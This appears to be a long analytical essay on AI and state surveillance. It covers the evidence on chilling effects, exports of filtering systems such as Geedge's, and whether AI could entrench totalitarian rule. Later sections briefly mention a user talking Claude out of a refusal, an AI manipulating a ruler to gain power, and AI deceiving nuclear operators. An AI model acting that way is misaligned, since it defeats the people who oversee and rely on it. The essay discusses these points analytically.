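Surveillance may also change how a government treats people who never protest. A ruler who doesn't know who the opponents are can prevent unrest by spending on everyone. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that digital surveillance removes the need for this spending. Suppose a town has 10,000 residents, 100 of them committed opponents. Giving every resident $10 in benefits costs $100,000. If officials can identify the 100 opponents and detain each for $200, they spend $20,000 and can cut everyone's benefits.

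Xu tested the argument by comparing Chinese counties that adopted digital surveillance systems with counties without them at the time. This method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the second group from the change in the first. Arrests of political activists and spending on public security rose with surveillance, while the provision of public goods fell.

The result depends on the two groups having had similar trends before the surveillance systems arrived. If counties adopted surveillance when officials expected trouble, some of the extra arrests would have happened anyway. The result concerns what officials did, so it is evidence for the first route, punishment, and for how surveillance can harm people who obey, but it does not show whether anyone became more cautious.

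### What people stop saying

Self-censorship is harder to observe than an arrest because it leaves no record of what people would have said. Researchers can instead measure what people read. In 2016 the legal scholar Jonathon Penney reported that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Snowden's revelations in June 2013. The study measured real behaviour, though other news could also have changed what people looked up.

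For *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (2025), Chen and Zhan ran two survey experiments in China with over 2,000 respondents. All of them read about the benefits of surveillance, and three of the four groups also read about what the state intended to do with it, such as monitoring the whole population. Respondents then judged four increasingly intrusive measures, starting with cameras in public areas. They weighed the risks and benefits of each technology rather than simply accepting or rejecting surveillance, so some measures lost support when the risks became clearer.

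*Knowing Is Disturbing*, by Guo and Kostka, uses a survey experiment and 50 interviews to study how people feel when they learn how digital control works. Its premise is that authoritarian states hide much of this control and use propaganda to make it seem normal. A government that tells people about the system to deter them may make them cautious, but it may also make them resent it. Cameras may cause less resentment than informers did, since no neighbour or colleague has betrayed anyone.

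Survey answers are weaker evidence than behavior, and they are weakest where an honest answer might be dangerous. A respondent who fears the state has a reason to say the cameras are fine. The two studies are therefore better evidence of attitudes to surveillance than of how much people keep to themselves.

Iran provides some evidence of how people act when they are watched. Between February and June 2025, Miaan recorded 18 cases in which courts ordered the closure of female artists' Instagram accounts. Filterwatch reports that many other women made their accounts private, stopped showing faces or left the platform, and that shops repeatedly declared their commitment to the rules. Punishing a few people is supposed to restrain many others in this way. But the report has no comparison group, and it may underrepresent women who carried on as before, since they had less reason to contact a helpdesk.

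### Protests under heavy surveillance

Dense surveillance has not prevented large protests in Iran. The government announced in the summer of 2022 that it would use face recognition in public places, and the protests over Amini's death began that September. New protests started on 28 December 2025, according to the UN Human Rights Council (2026). They grew from anger at a currency crash into nationwide marches against the Islamic Republic, and AP reports that the crackdown killed thousands. The threat of identification had not kept these protesters at home, and the state survived by using force against them.

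In November 2022, residents of Shanghai, Beijing and other Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns. Many held up blank sheets of paper, which had no words to censor. The government dropped most of its Covid restrictions within weeks, and police tracked down some of the protesters.

In the threshold model, a shock that angers everyone lowers many people's thresholds for protesting at once, and a modest increase in the fear of arrest may not offset this. Beraja and colleagues measured the effect of police AI on local unrest when the weather favoured protest, which is a much milder trigger. Their result may hold in ordinary months, but it doesn't show that cameras could stop a national uprising. The uprisings that do happen are also a biased sample, because protests that surveillance prevented do not appear in the news.

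People can make themselves harder to identify. Forbidden Stories describes Iranians who hid their faces with surgical masks, scarves or hoods while carrying out acts of sabotage. But a mask doesn't prevent tracking through a phone, and it may attract attention when few others wear one. Police can infer less from a covered face when more people cover theirs.

### Two graffiti cases in Russia

Reports of surveillance often credit AI with work that ordinary policing could have done. A Global Voices article on the spread of digital surveillance opens with two recent Russian cases. In June 2026 a court sentenced Sonya, a 15-year-old from the Stavropol region, to 70 hours of compulsory labour for writing the surname of opposition leader Alexei Navalny on a bus stop. Yuri, a pensioner in Astrakhan, received three years of restricted freedom for writing "No to War" on buildings in red marker.

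Nothing in the account of Sonya's case involves AI. The bus stop was in a district that the Center for Combating Extremism, a police unit known as Center E, was already monitoring. Police identified Yuri from surveillance footage, but an officer could have recognised him as a local man or followed him from camera to camera. His case is evidence of camera surveillance, but without a court file or police record showing how he was identified, it is unclear whether a program matched his face.

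The evidence is better for some earlier cases. Global Voices reports that police arrested Yevgeny Yesenov at his flat the day after a 2021 rally, following analysis of surveillance video, and that a court sentenced him to four years in a penal colony. The European Court of Human Rights examined the use of face recognition against Nikolay Glukhin.

How the police found someone matters a great deal for estimating what AI adds, because if a patrol would have caught the same person, a better program would not have changed the outcome. The method matters less for deterrence. Someone who reads that a pensioner was convicted after cameras recorded him may decide not to write a similar message, without asking how the police found him.

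### Language models

None of these studies measures what people do when they think a language model is reading their messages. Beraja and colleagues' data on unrest end in 2020 and concern face recognition. Xu's evidence comes from older digital systems, and the Iranian penalties depend mostly on reports, license plates, phones and identity databases. Anthropic and OpenAI have published cases of governments using language models for surveillance, but these include little about how the people being watched respond.

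AI could make the chilling effect of surveillance stronger or weaker. Coded language offers less protection against a program that can judge meaning, so people might stop discussing politics even with friends. But nobody can see the program, and people who don't know about it have no reason to be careful.

A convincing study would need a place where officials began reading messages on a known date, a similar place where they did not, and a measure of private speech in both. The measure is the hardest to get, because researchers would have to read the messages themselves or rely on people to describe what they no longer dare to write.

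## How surveillance and repression cross borders

Police in many countries use surveillance equipment that foreign companies designed, and some governments follow and threaten people who have moved abroad. Commentators often treat both as parts of one spreading system. But states can be connected in very different ways, and most of the connections give one government no say over another. The cases below fall on a scale of four degrees:

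- **Common supplier:** governments buy from the same company, but each runs its own system and picks its own targets.
- **Shared data:** governments give one another records or watchlists, so one can act on what another knows.
- **Reach abroad:** a government finds, threatens or silences people on another state's territory, with or without that state's help.
- **Common command:** one authority decides, for several countries, whom to watch and what happens to them.

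Ethiopia and Kazakhstan have bought internet filters from the same Chinese company, but this does not let either government see the other's files.

### Who supplies the equipment

One country's surveillance systems can come from suppliers on three continents. Amnesty International's report *Pakistan* (2025) uses trade databases and leaked files to trace two such systems. The Lawful Intercept Management System gives officers the calls, text messages and location of any phone number they enter. The Web Monitoring System blocks websites and virtual private networks (VPNs), services that hide which sites a person visits.

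| Part | Company | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Interception inside the phone networks | Utimaco | Germany |
| Monitoring centres where officers see the results | Datafusion | United Arab Emirates |
| First web filter, installed in 2018 | Sandvine, now AppLogic Networks | Canada |
| Web filter that replaced it in 2023 | Geedge Networks | China |
| Network hardware for the new filter | Niagara Networks | United States |
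| Software for the new filter | Thales | France |

Pakistan pays for both systems with public money. Phone companies must install the interception system to get a licence for mobile frequencies, according to Amnesty International's *Shadows of control*. The armed forces and the main spy agency, the ISI, can see the data. Amnesty International estimates that they can watch more than four million people at a time, or under 2 per cent of the population. Officers can see which encrypted websites a person visits but not what the person reads there.

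The sellers accept little responsibility. Niagara told Reuters that it follows American export rules and does not know who ends up using its products, and Datafusion said it sells monitoring centres only to law enforcement, according to The New Arab's *Pakistan spying on millions through phone-tapping, firewall, Amnesty says*.

Iran also buys from several countries. Global Voices reports that Iran has Chinese cameras and filtering equipment, as well as FindFace, a Russian face recognition program. Russia sells surveillance software to other authoritarian states, but up to 80 per cent of the cameras used in Russia in 2024 were Chinese products under Russian brands. In 2026 Russia's largest bank, Sberbank, began offering Russian language models to poorer countries.

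Surveillance tools can cross borders through a common supplier, and democracies both buy and supply them. British police recently bought face recognition that Israeli intelligence has used to track Palestinians in Gaza, according to Global Voices. Swedish, Canadian, American and Israeli firms have reportedly supplied Myanmar's army with tools such as software that extracts data from seized phones.

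### Counting the deals

In 2019, Steven Feldstein published the first widely used count of countries with AI surveillance, for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. He found it in 75 of 176 countries. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies 32. His index recorded whether a country had the technology, not how the country used it, and he had only one full-time researcher and some volunteers. He updated the index in 2022.

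Economists have since used his list of sales to build a larger one. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) could confirm an AI trade deal in only 313 of the index's 1,300 references. They then searched the websites and press coverage of every company in the index, and of 2,878 surveillance companies in a financial database. Software picked out the seller, buyer and year of each deal, and a person checked each entry. The final list has 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones.

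China had the most deals, with 250, followed by the United States with 215. For "smart city" systems, which usually include public cameras, China had 158 and Germany 124. One of the German deals was for security equipment from Bosch for the bridge that links Hong Kong and Macau.

China exports a great deal of everything, so the researchers compared surveillance AI with other advanced goods, such as robots and genetic products. For each pair of countries they recorded whether any trade took place, and they calculated

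advantage = (China's AI − other exporters' AI) − (China's other goods − other exporters' other goods)

After adjusting for distance and the size of each economy, this came to about 47 percentage points. Compared with its other advanced exports, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies. American sales did not favor autocracies and weak democracies in this way. Mature democracies still bought more surveillance AI in total, averaging 18 deals each compared with 8.5 for other countries, partly because they are richer.

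In autocracies and weak democracies, when unrest was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a Chinese deal in the same year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points, depending on the adjustments. It did not rise in the two years before or after. Mature democracies showed no such pattern, and neither did purchases from the United States. The link is only suggestive, because the rough 95 per cent range for the simplest version of the estimate just includes zero.

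Countries that bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest also tended to hold less fair elections afterwards. Among those that bought more than the median amount, 1 of 21 later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 of the others. With so few countries, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in that direction about one time in nine. Beraja and colleagues suggest that governments seeking more control both buy the technology and hold less fair elections, and they do not claim that the technology caused the decline. They found a similar but less certain decline after purchases from the United States.

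The data come from public announcements, so they miss secret sales. They don't show whether a system was switched on, and they include a price for only about 5 per cent of deals. Three of the 23 American companies in the data, IBM, Microsoft and Google, had announced limits on such sales, but China's tilt was already present before the first of these limits in 2018. The data end in 2021, before governments could buy today's language models.

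### The Geedge leak

Geedge Networks is the best-documented case of a company selling whole national internet filters. Its chief scientist is Fang Binxing, known as the father of the Great Firewall, China's internet filtering system. Many of its engineers came from MESA, a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In September 2025, about 600 gigabytes of files from the company and the laboratory appeared online. According to Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak*, the files show sales to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia, Kazakhstan and at least one country they do not identify, as well as work for Chinese regions including Xinjiang.

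The main product is a firewall called the Tiangou Secure Gateway. It works roughly like this:

1. An internet provider installs the gateway where its customers' traffic passes through.
2. The gateway inspects each connection, including the contents if they are not encrypted. Engineers call this deep packet inspection.
3. If the contents are encrypted, it looks for other clues. The start of a connection often reveals the name of the website, and the size and timing of the data can give away a VPN.
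4. It compares what it finds with the client's rules, then lets the connection through, slows it down or blocks it.

The products can do more than block. OSnews' *China is selling its Great Firewall censorship tools to countries* quotes a list of their functions by InterSecLab, a digital security laboratory that studied the files. The list includes locating mobile phones in real time, examining traffic in one area during a protest, giving individual users reputation scores and infecting them with malware. A client may use only some of these functions.

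InterSecLab learned of the files around December 2024 and spent ten months verifying them with partner organisations, according to Anonymous Network Community's *The Internet Coup* (2025). Amnesty International compared them with trade records. Thales confirmed that Geedge was a client but said it had nothing to do with the product's surveillance function, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025).

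Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, built a working copy of the firewall from the leaked code. They found quirks in how it generates random numbers and reads traffic, then used them to identify the same or similar software in China's Great Firewall, a match that would have been very hard to forge.

In *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) tested 6.9 million web domains from the files for censorship in five locations. About 319,000 of them (5 per cent) were censored, and 94 per cent of those were missing from the two lists that censorship researchers use most. The rest were not censored in the tests, so a domain's appearance in the files does not mean that anyone blocks it.

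InterSecLab argues that such exports create the conditions for a ["federated system of internet governance"](InterSecLab), in which Chinese companies equip client governments and learn from each installation.

 

A company can learn from an installation by collecting fault reports or by copying a client's traffic, and only copying traffic would count as shared data. Geedge does keep one form of control over its customers, because the Thales software lets it disable a product when a subscription ends.

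### Myanmar

Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021 and suspended the main legal protections against warrantless surveillance within two weeks. It has since expanded camera networks in the largest cities, using Huawei, Dahua and Hikvision equipment that can recognise faces and number plates, according to Human Rights Myanmar. It is also building a national database from census records on up to 51 million people and adding fingerprints, iris scans and face scans.

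Myanmar's army began using a new web filter at the end of May 2024. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar* records that in June the campaign group Justice For Myanmar identified the filter from planning documents as Geedge's gateway. InterSecLab learned of the leaked files only months later, so the planning documents are separate evidence of the sale. Technicians from China reportedly installed the filter for a department of the transport ministry, working through a local military broker.

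Justice For Myanmar's *Report reveals how China's Geedge Networks and Myanmar telecoms companies are enabling* (2025) names 13 telecommunications companies that help keep the system running and says the system exposes the online activity of 33.4 million people. One of the companies, Frontiir, had received investment from Denmark, Norway and Britain. Frontiir denies helping with surveillance or censorship, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025).

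It is less clear how much of this uses AI. Human Rights Myanmar says the army arrested at least 1,657 people between March and May 2025 using "AI-powered targeting technology". But it describes many of the AI functions in the army's databases as potential, and a checkpoint computer that looks up identity numbers on a wanted list could produce the same arrests without AI. The organisation also says AI can let the filter recognise sarcasm and coded language, but this would not work on end-to-end encrypted messages, which the filter cannot read.

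Myanmar depends on its supplier, Geedge, more than Pakistan does, because foreign technicians reportedly installed the system. Even so, the two countries only share a supplier. Justice For Myanmar says Geedge may be aiding and abetting crimes against humanity, which would mean helping the army rather than directing it.

### Records that governments share

Governments exchanged police records long before they had AI. Interpol, the international police organisation, circulates red notices, which ask police worldwide to find a wanted person and hold them for possible extradition. Interpol's constitution forbids political cases, but some get through. In July 2021 Moroccan police arrested Idris Hasan, a Uyghur computer engineer, on a red notice that China had requested. Interpol cancelled the notice the following month, but Morocco held him until 2025. In a release reposted in Martin Plaut's *Authoritarian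 Collaboration Fueled Transnational Repression in 2025* (2026), Freedom House urges Interpol's members to consider giving more money to the two bodies that find and delete such requests.

A 2017 UN Security Council resolution requires states to keep watchlists of suspected terrorists and collect biometric data, and encourages them to share both. Harrison and Wisniak (2026) warn in *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression* that repressive governments can use this resolution, two cybercrime treaties and Interpol to get information about exiles. Each also has an ordinary use, since police would struggle to catch people who flee abroad if they could not ask other countries for records.

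Democracies and autocracies both share surveillance data across borders. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intercepted communications in an alliance known as the Five Eyes. Critics say this lets an agency receive information from a partner that its own country's law would not let it collect. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose members include China, Russia, India and Iran, has an office in Tashkent that keeps joint records on people and groups its members accuse of terrorism, separatism or extremism. A British court can hear a complaint about the Five Eyes, but a Uyghur named in the Tashkent records has no independent court to turn to in China.

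Face recognition makes shared watchlists more powerful, but pooling lists also leads to more errors, because longer lists produce more false matches. Different companies' face templates are generally incompatible, so governments with different suppliers must exchange photographs and convert them into templates again. Governments with the same program could exchange templates directly, so a common supplier can make it easier to share data later.

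### Finding and silencing people abroad

Most transnational repression uses old methods, such as threatening an exile's relatives at home or persuading another government to send the exile back. In February 2025 Thailand deported 40 Uyghurs to China after holding them for more than ten years. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan (2026), in *Collaboration and Resistance*, found that cooperation among authoritarian governments fuelled such repression in 2025. Democracies contribute too, because flaws in their migration systems can lead them to send exiled activists back to the governments they fled.

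*Automating Repression Beyond Borders* (Harrison and Wisniak, 2026), a report for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, is the fullest survey of AI's role in cross-border repression. Harrison and Wisniak call it exploratory, and it mixes real cases with hypothetical ones, partly because outsiders can rarely tell whether a given tool uses AI. The table lists the real and hypothetical cases separately.

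| Use of AI | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Deepfake video to discredit Rushan Abbas, a Uyghur campaigner in the United States | Documented in 2025; her organisation blames the Chinese government |
| Scanning social media for 26 topics in Egypt | Reported at home; use against Egyptians abroad is an inference |
| Face recognition for police in Istanbul and Kigali | Documented at home; no case shown of its use to find a foreign exile |
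| Matching photographs of protests abroad with a national face database | Possible |
| Tracking one person through linked cameras in several countries | Possible |
| Predictive programs that flag exiles at borders or in visa applications | Possible |
| Banks refusing exiles' accounts because of foreign pressure | The researchers suspect it but had seen no evidence |
| AI agents that map exile communities and rank targets | Possible |

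In May 2026 an AI-generated harassment campaign came to light against Laura Harth, a researcher in Europe who had exposed China's overseas police stations, according to Impiombato and Chang's *China's transnational interference threatens digital rights globally*. The Iranian unit that Anthropic caught analysing tweets with Claude was partly looking for diaspora accounts. These cases involve writing, making images or sorting text, and none involves using cameras to recognise exiles abroad.

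Some of the most intrusive digital methods need no AI. Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, takes over a target's phone, and Harrison and Wisniak note that AI is not currently a fundamental part of it. Citizen Lab's *Digital Transnational Repression* describes two groups aligned with China that impersonated journalists and civil society organisations. Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, sees this as part of a shift towards attacks by private contractors.

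AI reduces the labour of watching exiles. A government once needed staff who could read every language its exiles used, but a language model can now translate their posts and draft replies. For example, a Chinese operator whom Anthropic caught recruiting informants in Syria spoke no Arabic. Arresting or deporting an exile still requires agents in the host country or a cooperative host government, so a government can list 10,000 critics abroad much more easily than it can act against them.

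### Why a common supplier is not common control

Governments buy Chinese surveillance technology for their own purposes, which the idea that China is exporting its political system understates. Pakistan's telecommunications regulator invited bids for a web filter in 2018 and got a Canadian one. When the Canadian company withdrew, Pakistan replaced the filter with a Chinese system and kept filtering. Beraja and colleagues found that purchases rise in years of unrest, which also suggests that buyers are acting on their own needs. They found no sign that Chinese aid steers the sales, although their data could not test for hidden subsidies.

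Many exported systems also work less well than their sellers claim. Huawei claimed that its cameras had cut crime in Nairobi by 46 per cent in 2015. In 2019 Jonathan Hillman and Maesea McCalpin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, found that Kenyan police had recorded a much smaller fall, and that reported crime in the city later rose again. These results are a reason not to assume that a system works because a government has signed a contract for it. Cameras that do little against theft could still work against protesters, who may gather in a few known places.

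Suppliers have some power over the governments that buy their equipment, but they cannot decide whom those governments' police arrest. A company can end a licence, withhold repairs or hide a backdoor in the equipment, and may be able to switch off a filter. A government that depends on one supplier may also avoid offending that supplier's home country. Buying from several countries, as Iran and Pakistan do, weakens that pressure.

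In none of the cases documented here do different countries' security services share a single command. The closest historical parallel may be the Soviet bloc, whose security services contributed to a joint computer database in Moscow, known as SOUD, from around 1980. Moscow had great influence over its allies, but the Stasi still answered to East Germany's own party leaders. A state can extend its command across a recognised border by occupying another state's land. In 2022 Russian forces in occupied parts of Ukraine photographed and fingerprinted civilians and searched their phones at "filtration" points. Russia imposed this system by military force, and only in territory its army held.

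## Could one totalitarian system span many countries and last?

No single authority today decides, for several recognised countries, whom the police watch and what happens to them. Some writers argue that AI could make such an authority possible and keep it in power for centuries. Their argument has four parts:

1. Totalitarian regimes have ended through foreign pressure, revolt, the defection of their own elites, or a failed succession.
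2. AI could weaken each of these causes.
3. AI could also help one regime, or a group of them, to dominate many countries.
4. A regime that had escaped all four causes could therefore rule for a very long time.

The conclusion goes further than the history supports, because there have been few totalitarian regimes, and one that survived the four familiar dangers might still fall for a reason nobody has seen yet.

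### How totalitarian regimes have ended

The economist Bryan Caplan examined how totalitarian regimes ended in "The totalitarian threat", his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The Nazis ruled for 12 years and lost power only through military defeat. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy than he did, so Caplan thinks a more cautious Hitler would have stayed dictator for life. The Khmer Rouge, who killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people, ruled for four years before a foreign army removed them.

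In the Soviet Union and China, change began when the dictator died. Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, released most of the forced labourers and let some of Stalin's victims back into the party. His criticism of Stalin demoralised Communists at home and abroad. Later leaders stopped the public criticism, but in 1985 they chose Mikhail Gorbachev, whose modest reforms grew beyond his control, and by 1991 the Soviet Union had collapsed. After Mao died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping let farmers return to something close to private farming and gave ideology a much smaller place in daily life. Caplan describes China after these changes as authoritarian.

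Communist rule in the Soviet Union and China was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. Caplan wrote in a 2010 post for the economics blog Econlib that Gorbachev's generation "just weren't evil enough to retain power". That gives the crowds of 1989 too little credit, but they succeeded only after Moscow had stopped sending troops to save its allies.

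Caplan thinks the later leaders lost faith because officials who travelled saw that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can shut out the rest of the world, but then it cannot borrow new ideas, and it may fall so far behind that a foreign army can remove it at little risk. The historian Stephen Kotkin described a similar problem on the Dwarkesh Podcast: a modern power needs engineers, but its rulers do not want educated people to have their own ideas about politics. Caplan thinks ordinary authoritarian regimes have an easier time because many of them offer a reasonable standard of living and can tolerate contact with other countries. The system most likely to last may therefore be authoritarian but not totalitarian.

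These regimes also seem to soften with age. Caplan argues in Bet On It's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* that revolutions bring ruthless believers to power, while established regimes attract cautious careerists. North Korea is the obvious exception. One family has ruled it since 1948, longer than the Communists ruled the Soviet Union, and has handed power from father to son twice without liberalising. Nuclear weapons and Chinese support have so far protected it from the fate Caplan predicts for closed countries.

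Nazi Germany lasted 12 years, the Khmer Rouge 4, Mao's China 27 and the Soviet Union 74, and North Korea has lasted 78 so far. That makes four endings in 195 years of rule, a failure rate of roughly 2 per cent a year. The choice of regimes is arbitrary, and many historians would not call the Soviet Union totalitarian in its last decades, so the true rate could easily be half or double that.

### Stopping revolts

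Revolt ended few of these regimes, but it would be a greater threat to a system that spanned many countries, because a foreign ruler has to control people who have their own language, history and idea of independence. Such people broke up the European colonial empires in the twentieth century.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagines how AI could be used to keep people under control. AI systems could read all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never say so openly. Armed drones could follow every citizen, and chatbots that had gathered information about people for years could shape their opinions. He is writing about AI with the abilities of a country of geniuses, far beyond the tools that police have used so far. Those tools seem to have reduced local unrest in China,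 but they have not prevented national uprisings in Iran. Most of the measured effect of AI persuasion faded within months.

In his chapter, Caplan takes the danger seriously but doubts that better surveillance would make totalitarian rule last longer, since the later Soviet Union kept its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. If revolt did not end these regimes, preventing it more efficiently would add little. The objection is weaker for an empire, and for a government like Iran's, which has had to use mass killing to survive.

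Citizens would have AI too. Photocopiers and fax machines helped people behind the Iron Curtain learn about the outside world and organise, and an open-weight model could help a banned group translate, write and check its own security. Amodei replies that only comparably powerful AI can counter powerful AI, and ordinary people do not own large data centres. He is probably right about drones. But end-to-end encryption works even on a cheap phone, so a state would have to break into the phone itself to read messages, which Amodei thinks powerful AI could do.

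### Disloyal officials and false reports

In 2008 Caplan argued that the main threat to a totalitarian regime is the secret sceptic inside the party, and suggested that brain scans, drugs that make people docile, or genetic tests might one day keep such people out. A program that reads officials' messages is much closer to existing technology. Suppose it screens 1,000 senior officials, ten of them sceptics, and catches nine of the sceptics but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. The ruler gets a list of about 59 people, about 50 of them loyal. A ruler like Stalin would accept these errors, but officials who know that loyalty will not protect them have a reason to plot.

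A sceptic can also stay silent, and the people who run the screening have sympathies of their own. Yuri Andropov headed the KGB, the Soviet security service, for 15 years and knew as much about dissent as anyone in the country, yet he helped to promote the future reformer Mikhail Gorbachev.

Fear also leads subordinates to hide bad news from a ruler who may punish them for it, which is called the dictator's information problem. Caplan notes that pointing out a coming disaster comes close to dissent. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. During Mao's Great Leap Forward, a campaign to transform farming and industry in a few years, local officials reported harvests that did not exist, and about 30 million people starved. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a theoretical paper, models how repression makes the problem worse. In its model, repression makes the ruler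 safer for the moment but raises what he stands to lose if he falls, so he prefers loyal subordinates to competent ones and makes more disastrous decisions.

AI might let a ruler bypass the officials who filter information. If each of five levels of officials removes a fifth of the bad news, only about a third reaches the top (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). A program that estimates harvests from satellite pictures skips all five levels. In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI could bring a large historical change by making centralised information processing work better than before. Twentieth-century dictatorships sent all information to one centre, which could not process it, while democracies spread the work among many institutions.

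The remedy works better for measuring crops than for measuring opinions, because of the authoritarian data problem. Officials in Xinjiang who could not finish their checks recorded that everything was fine, and a central program would have treated their entries as facts. Engineers who depend on the ruler also have a reason to build a system that produces results he likes.

The economist Friedrich Hayek made a related argument against central planning in 1945. Much useful knowledge is local and short-lived, such as which machine is standing idle this week, and market prices pass it on without anyone having to collect it. More computing power helps a planner use the knowledge that sensors can record, but it helps less with knowledge that appears only when people are free to try something, such as whether customers want a product nobody has made.

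Both problems make a regime poorer and more prone to blunders, which is dangerous if stronger neighbours can take advantage. But Stalin and Mao stayed in power despite terrible blunders, and Caplan points out that a totalitarian world government could stagnate without falling behind anyone. So these objections are strong reasons to doubt that such a system could arise, but much weaker reasons to doubt that it could last once it had no rivals.

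### Replacing the heir with a machine

Some rulers have tried to put off the problem of succession by living longer. Kim Il-Sung, who founded North Korea, put public money into longevity research and had blood transfusions from young people, according to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Nursultan Nazarbayev, who ruled Kazakhstan for nearly three decades, spent millions on trying to extend his life, which reportedly produced a yoghurt drink. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if medicine could have kept them in peak condition.

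AI offers another possibility, a successor that never changes its mind. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, examine it for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. By lock-in they mean that some set of values or some institution becomes fixed far into the future. They argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed goals perfectly, and to build institutions that pursue those goals for millions and perhaps trillions of years. Applied to a dictator, the idea works roughly like this:

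1. The ruler has engineers train an AI to pursue his goals and puts it in charge of the army, the police and the computer networks.
2. They store copies of it in many places.
3. The copies compare themselves regularly, and the majority overwrites any copy that has changed.
4. When the hardware wears out, the AI moves to new machines.

Comparing copies protects very well against accidental damage. If each of three copies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error in a given item, the chance that at least two are wrong is about 3 in a million, and more copies make it smaller. People have no similar way of checking that their children share their beliefs.

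If the engineers train the wrong goal into the AI, every copy will preserve the mistake. Current models also give a dictator reason to doubt that an AI would keep its original goals, since a user talked Claude out of a refusal and Perplexity retrained R1 to drop its political limits. Anyone with access to the AI's files can change its goals, so the ruler would still depend on the loyalty of whoever guards those files.

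Harari argues that dictatorships rely on fear, but a chatbot can't be threatened with prison or harm to its family. He also asks how engineers would teach a chatbot that Russia's constitution promises free speech but that nobody should take the promise seriously. He recalls the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control what he heard, until Sejanus held much of the real power. An AI trying to gain power in a dictatorship would only have to manipulate one suspicious man, while in a democracy it would have to get around courts, parliaments and newspapers. A careful ruler might therefore refuse to give AI as much control as lock-in requires.

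Finnveden and colleagues make a claim about what would be technically feasible, which is little evidence of whether anyone will do it. They also assume that no outside power stops the institution, so their claim holds only if the regime has already dealt with its rivals.

### Four ways to rule many countries

Four routes to a system over many countries appear in this literature, and they have very different obstacles.

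| Route | Closest precedent | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| One state conquers or coerces the rest | Mongol and British empires | Rivals copy the technology or have nuclear weapons |
| A pact of regimes keeps its members in power | Soviet bloc | One member reforms and the others see the results |
| Governments set up worldwide monitoring for safety, and someone abuses it | None on this scale | States are reluctant to give up control of their own police |
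| Linked AI systems make decisions that officials no longer control | None | The systems may not pursue any common goal |

Conquest on a large scale is possible without computers. According to 80,000 Hours, the Mongols ruled about 30 per cent of the world's people and the British Empire about a quarter. Amodei thinks AI could make even larger conquests possible. If one country had AI equivalent to a data centre full of geniuses and the others had nothing like it, he expects the contest to resemble a war between humans and mice. He fears the leader would keep its lead, because each generation of AI can help design the next.

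Caplan disagrees, arguing in a footnote that modern communications make it highly implausible that the first country with a breakthrough could keep it to itself for long enough to remake world politics. The spread of open-weight models supports his argument. But the faster the technology improves, the shorter the monopoly a country needs. A rival six months behind has about 70 per cent of the leader's ability if AI doubles in ability every year, but less than 2 per cent if it doubles every month.

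Nuclear weapons are a second obstacle. Amodei suggests that powerful AI might find submarines, deceive the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He also suggests that a country could fall to surveillance and propaganda without any clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. He admits that none of this may work. An attacker would need to be almost certain of success, because a single surviving submarine can destroy many cities.

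The dominant state need not start out as a dictatorship. Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then democracies with advanced AI, then undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and then AI companies like his own. Yet he wants a coalition of democracies to achieve predominance in AI, which would create the concentration of power he fears, though among governments he trusts more. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that critics pointed to Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* objects that he treats the race between companies as a force of nature, when leaders like him choose to take part. These critics question his motives and his remedy more than his description of the danger.

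A pact between totalitarian states would make conquest unnecessary. George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* divides the world among three totalitarian states that are always at war. Caplan takes the idea seriously because officials would have no freer country to compare with their own, and permanent enemies would help each regime keep its people committed. Amodei also warns of rival autocratic spheres, each too strong for its own people to overthrow. Harari describes a "Silicon Curtain" that divides the world between digital empires with separate networks and software.

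A large pact is more likely than a small one to lose a member. If 20 regimes each had a 0.2 per cent chance of collapsing in any year, independently of one another, the chance that at least one would fall within a century would be about 98 per cent. With three regimes it would be about 45 per cent. A pact can make up for this only if its members rescue one another, as Soviet troops did in Hungary in 1956 and Warsaw Pact troops did in Czechoslovakia in 1968. When Moscow stopped intervening in 1989, the allied regimes fell within months of each other. Today's authoritarian governments have much looser links than the Soviet bloc had, such as shared records and suppliers.

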